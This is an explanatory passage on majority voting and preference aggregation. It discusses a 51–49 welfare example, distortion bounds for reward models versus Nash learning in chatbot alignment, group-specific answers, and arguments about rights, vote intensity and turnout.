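Suppose a policy would make 51 people better off by 1 each and 49 people worse off by 10 each. Everyone knows the facts, nobody controls the agenda, and there are only two options. The policy passes by 51 to 49. The total gain is 51 and the total loss is 490, so the group is worse off by 439, an average of 4.39 per person. None of the earlier repairs would stop this, because the majority is getting what it voted for.

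A 64% rule would block the policy, but it can also preserve one just as bad. If a policy already in force leaves 60 people worse off by 10 each and 40 people better off by 1 each, the 60 votes against it would be enough to repeal it under a simple majority rule but not under a 64% rule.

If the gains and losses are in money, the 49 could pay each of the others 2 to drop the policy. That would cost the 49 about 2.08 each instead of 10, and everyone would prefer the deal to the policy. But somebody has to be allowed to propose the deal, and allowing such deals gives people a reason to threaten harmful policies to get paid off. It also turns the decision into a division of money, in which agenda setters have the most power.

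### How much can comparisons hide?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how badly a training method can do because it sees only which answer people chose, not how much they cared. They assume each answer gives each person a utility (benefit) between 0 and 1. A method's distortion is the highest average utility any answer could give, divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst possible population. A distortion of 1 is perfect, while a distortion of 3 means people may get only a third of the average utility they could have had.

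People choose somewhat randomly in this model. If one answer is worth *u* to a person and another is worth *v*, the person picks the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(*u* − *v*))). Here β measures how consistently people pick the answer they prefer, whereas earlier it measured how strongly training follows the reward.

This randomness can protect a minority. In a rescaled version of the 51–49 example, each loser loses 1 and each winner gains 0.1. If β is 5, each winner votes for the policy only 62% of the time, because they have little at stake, and each loser does so less than 1% of the time. The policy gets 32% of the vote and fails. It wins only if β is above about 39, when the winners vote for it at least 98% of the time. With enough votes, we can infer how much people care from how inconsistently they vote, which would be impossible if they were perfectly consistent.

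Some loss is unavoidable even so. Suppose β is 5 and there are many possible answers. Answer A has a utility of 1 for 20% of people and 0 for everyone else. Every other answer has a utility of 0.1 for the 80% and 0 for the 20%. The minority picks A over another answer 99% of the time and the majority picks A 38% of the time, so overall A wins half of its comparisons. Comparisons between the other answers are also even. The vote totals are therefore the same for every answer, although A's average utility is 0.20 and the others' is 0.08.

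Gölz and colleagues use this kind of population to prove that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below (β/2)(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)), which is close to β/2 when β is large. Nash learning, which aims for a maximal lottery, achieves exactly this limit. With three or more answers, a standard reward model's worst-case distortion is always above the limit but never above the limit's square, and it grows at least about as fast as β.

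| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Nash learning's distortion | Upper bound for a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The gap widens when training has to keep the chatbot close to its earlier behavior, as it usually does. Nash learning's guarantee still holds relative to the best chatbot that is equally close, but a reward model's distortion can grow exponentially with β, and for some ways of choosing which pairs to compare it has no limit. The reward model fits common comparisons best, so if annotators mostly compare A and B with C, its estimate of A against B may be wrong. That error becomes serious if the chatbot can hardly ever write C and has to choose between A and B.

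These are worst cases, so they don't measure how much today's chatbots lose. They also depend on people being less consistent when they care less. An annotator might always prefer shorter paragraphs and still be torn about medical advice that matters far more to her. The votes would then exaggerate the importance of paragraph length.

### Asking for more, or giving people different answers

More informative feedback can reduce the loss. One comparison per person cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two answers from one split evenly between people who love the first and people who love the second. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough, under some conditions on how preferences are structured. The time people take to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

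A developer who had this information would still have to choose how to combine people's utilities. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half of the people 3 and the other half 1. Adding utilities ranks the two answers equally, while multiplying them favors the first, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. More information about preferences would not show which method is right.

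A chatbot can avoid some of these conflicts by answering different people differently. Suppose half of its users value only one answer and half value only another. Any single answer, or any fixed lottery between the two, gives an average utility of one half, but giving each user the answer they value raises the average to 1. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a training method that does this for groups the developer names in advance, even if the groups overlap. The method extends Nash learning's guarantee to every group at once, relative to the best fixed lottery for each group.

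A test of the method used people's ratings of four coffees. It simulated one comparison per person for training and used other ratings to measure the results. In the group that fared worst, average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning. Small groups need much more data, because the error depends on how many of their members take part. For the same accuracy, a group with 1% of users needs about 100 times as many comparisons in total as the whole population would. The approach also suits coffee and chatbots better than laws, because a town can't set a different speed limit for each driver.

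### The case for majority approval

Supporters of majority rule can accept the 51–49 example and still defend the vote. Giving everyone an equal say treats people as equals even when they disagree about what is good for them, and nobody has to decide whose loss counts for more. In *On the Robustness of Majority Rule*, Dasgupta and Maskin (2008) extend the mathematical case for majority rule beyond May's two options. They list five conditions, which include treating voters and options alike and ignoring irrelevant alternatives, and prove that majority rule meets all five for a wider range of possible preferences than essentially any other voting rule. Maura-Rivero and colleagues apply the principle to chatbots, arguing that if a majority prefers one answer to all the others, the model should give that answer.

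An AI developer who relies on majority approval still has to choose who votes, on what question, and after how much information. But other people can inspect those choices and object to them, and a developer who writes down the values directly makes all of these choices and more.

### Rights and the tyranny of the majority

The oldest objection to majority rule is that a majority can oppress a minority. One reply is that the majority is often not a fixed group. Miller points out that people speak of "the majority" and "the minority" as if each were a single identifiable group, which makes majority rule look like a system of permanent winners and losers. If coalitions keep changing, the losers of one vote can win a later one, and a minority may find it easier to break up an unstable majority.

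This makes the losses fairer but not smaller. If the town voted on many policies like the one above, and chance decided each time who was among the 49, everyone would still lose an average of 4.39 per vote. The reply fails altogether when the same people are outnumbered every time, as with a small religious group.

Defenders of rights would take some outcomes off the ballot, such as any policy that leaves a person more than 5 worse off. Majoritarians will object that whoever sets the limit, whether judges or developers, can be wrong or biased too, and that a limit protecting one minority's property may prevent relief for another. The group could vote on the limit before anyone knows who will need it, but a majority that can adopt a right can usually repeal it. The underlying disagreement is whether people have claims on each other that don't depend on majority approval. If such claims exist,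 training on votes can't supply them, so developers have to impose them as limits on what the system may propose.

### Counting how much people care

Weighting votes by intensity would defeat the 51–49 policy, but people can exaggerate, as the labeler who cared about detail did. A fixed budget of votes discourages this, because exaggerating on one proposal leaves fewer votes for the others. Suppose each person has ten votes to spread over ten proposals. If the 49 each put five votes on the 51–49 policy and the 51 each put one, it fails by 245 to 51. An agenda setter could respond by threatening the 49 with several harmful proposals at once, so that they run out of votes.

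Kwiek (2012), in *Repeated Voting with Complete Information*, studied another method, in which a committee votes repeatedly until it reaches a supermajority, and delay hurts every member. Repeated voting can do better than simple majority rule, which ignores how strongly voters hold their opinions, but it shifts power from the median voter to more extreme ones.

Majority rule may already account for intensity of preference if voting is voluntary and takes effort. Krishna and Morgan (2012), in *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare*, prove that turnout in large elections of this kind adjusts so that the side with more at stake in total wins. They also find that no supermajority rule has this property. Suppose 10,000 people are divided as in the 51–49 example, and those with ten times as much at stake are ten times as likely to vote. If turnout is 5% among the 51% who gain from the policy and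 50% among the 49% who lose, the policy fails by 2,450 votes to 255.

This is a serious reply to the objection about real elections, though it assumes that voting is equally easy for both sides. It doesn't help a typical vote-trained system. Developers pay annotators for every comparison, and simulated voters always vote, so turnout can't be used to judge what is at stake.

### Reasons beyond preferences

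Some questions, such as whether a bridge can carry a truck, have answers that don't depend on anyone's preferences. Annotators' votes on these questions are only evidence, and may be poor evidence. If each of 101 independent annotators has a 40% chance of being right, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time. Measurements and expert tests should override the vote in such cases. A majoritarian can agree, since the voters themselves would presumably want the bridge to stand.

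Moral questions are harder because nothing like a load test can check the answer. Someone who thinks the majority is wrong about how to treat prisoners can offer reasons, but majoritarians reply that those reasons belong in the debate before the vote. An authority that overrules the voters needs grounds for thinking it judges better than they do. That reply is strong when everyone affected can take part, but prisoners often can't vote, and neither can children or people not yet born. A group also can't fairly decide by majority vote who should be included, because somebody has to decide who takes part in that vote.
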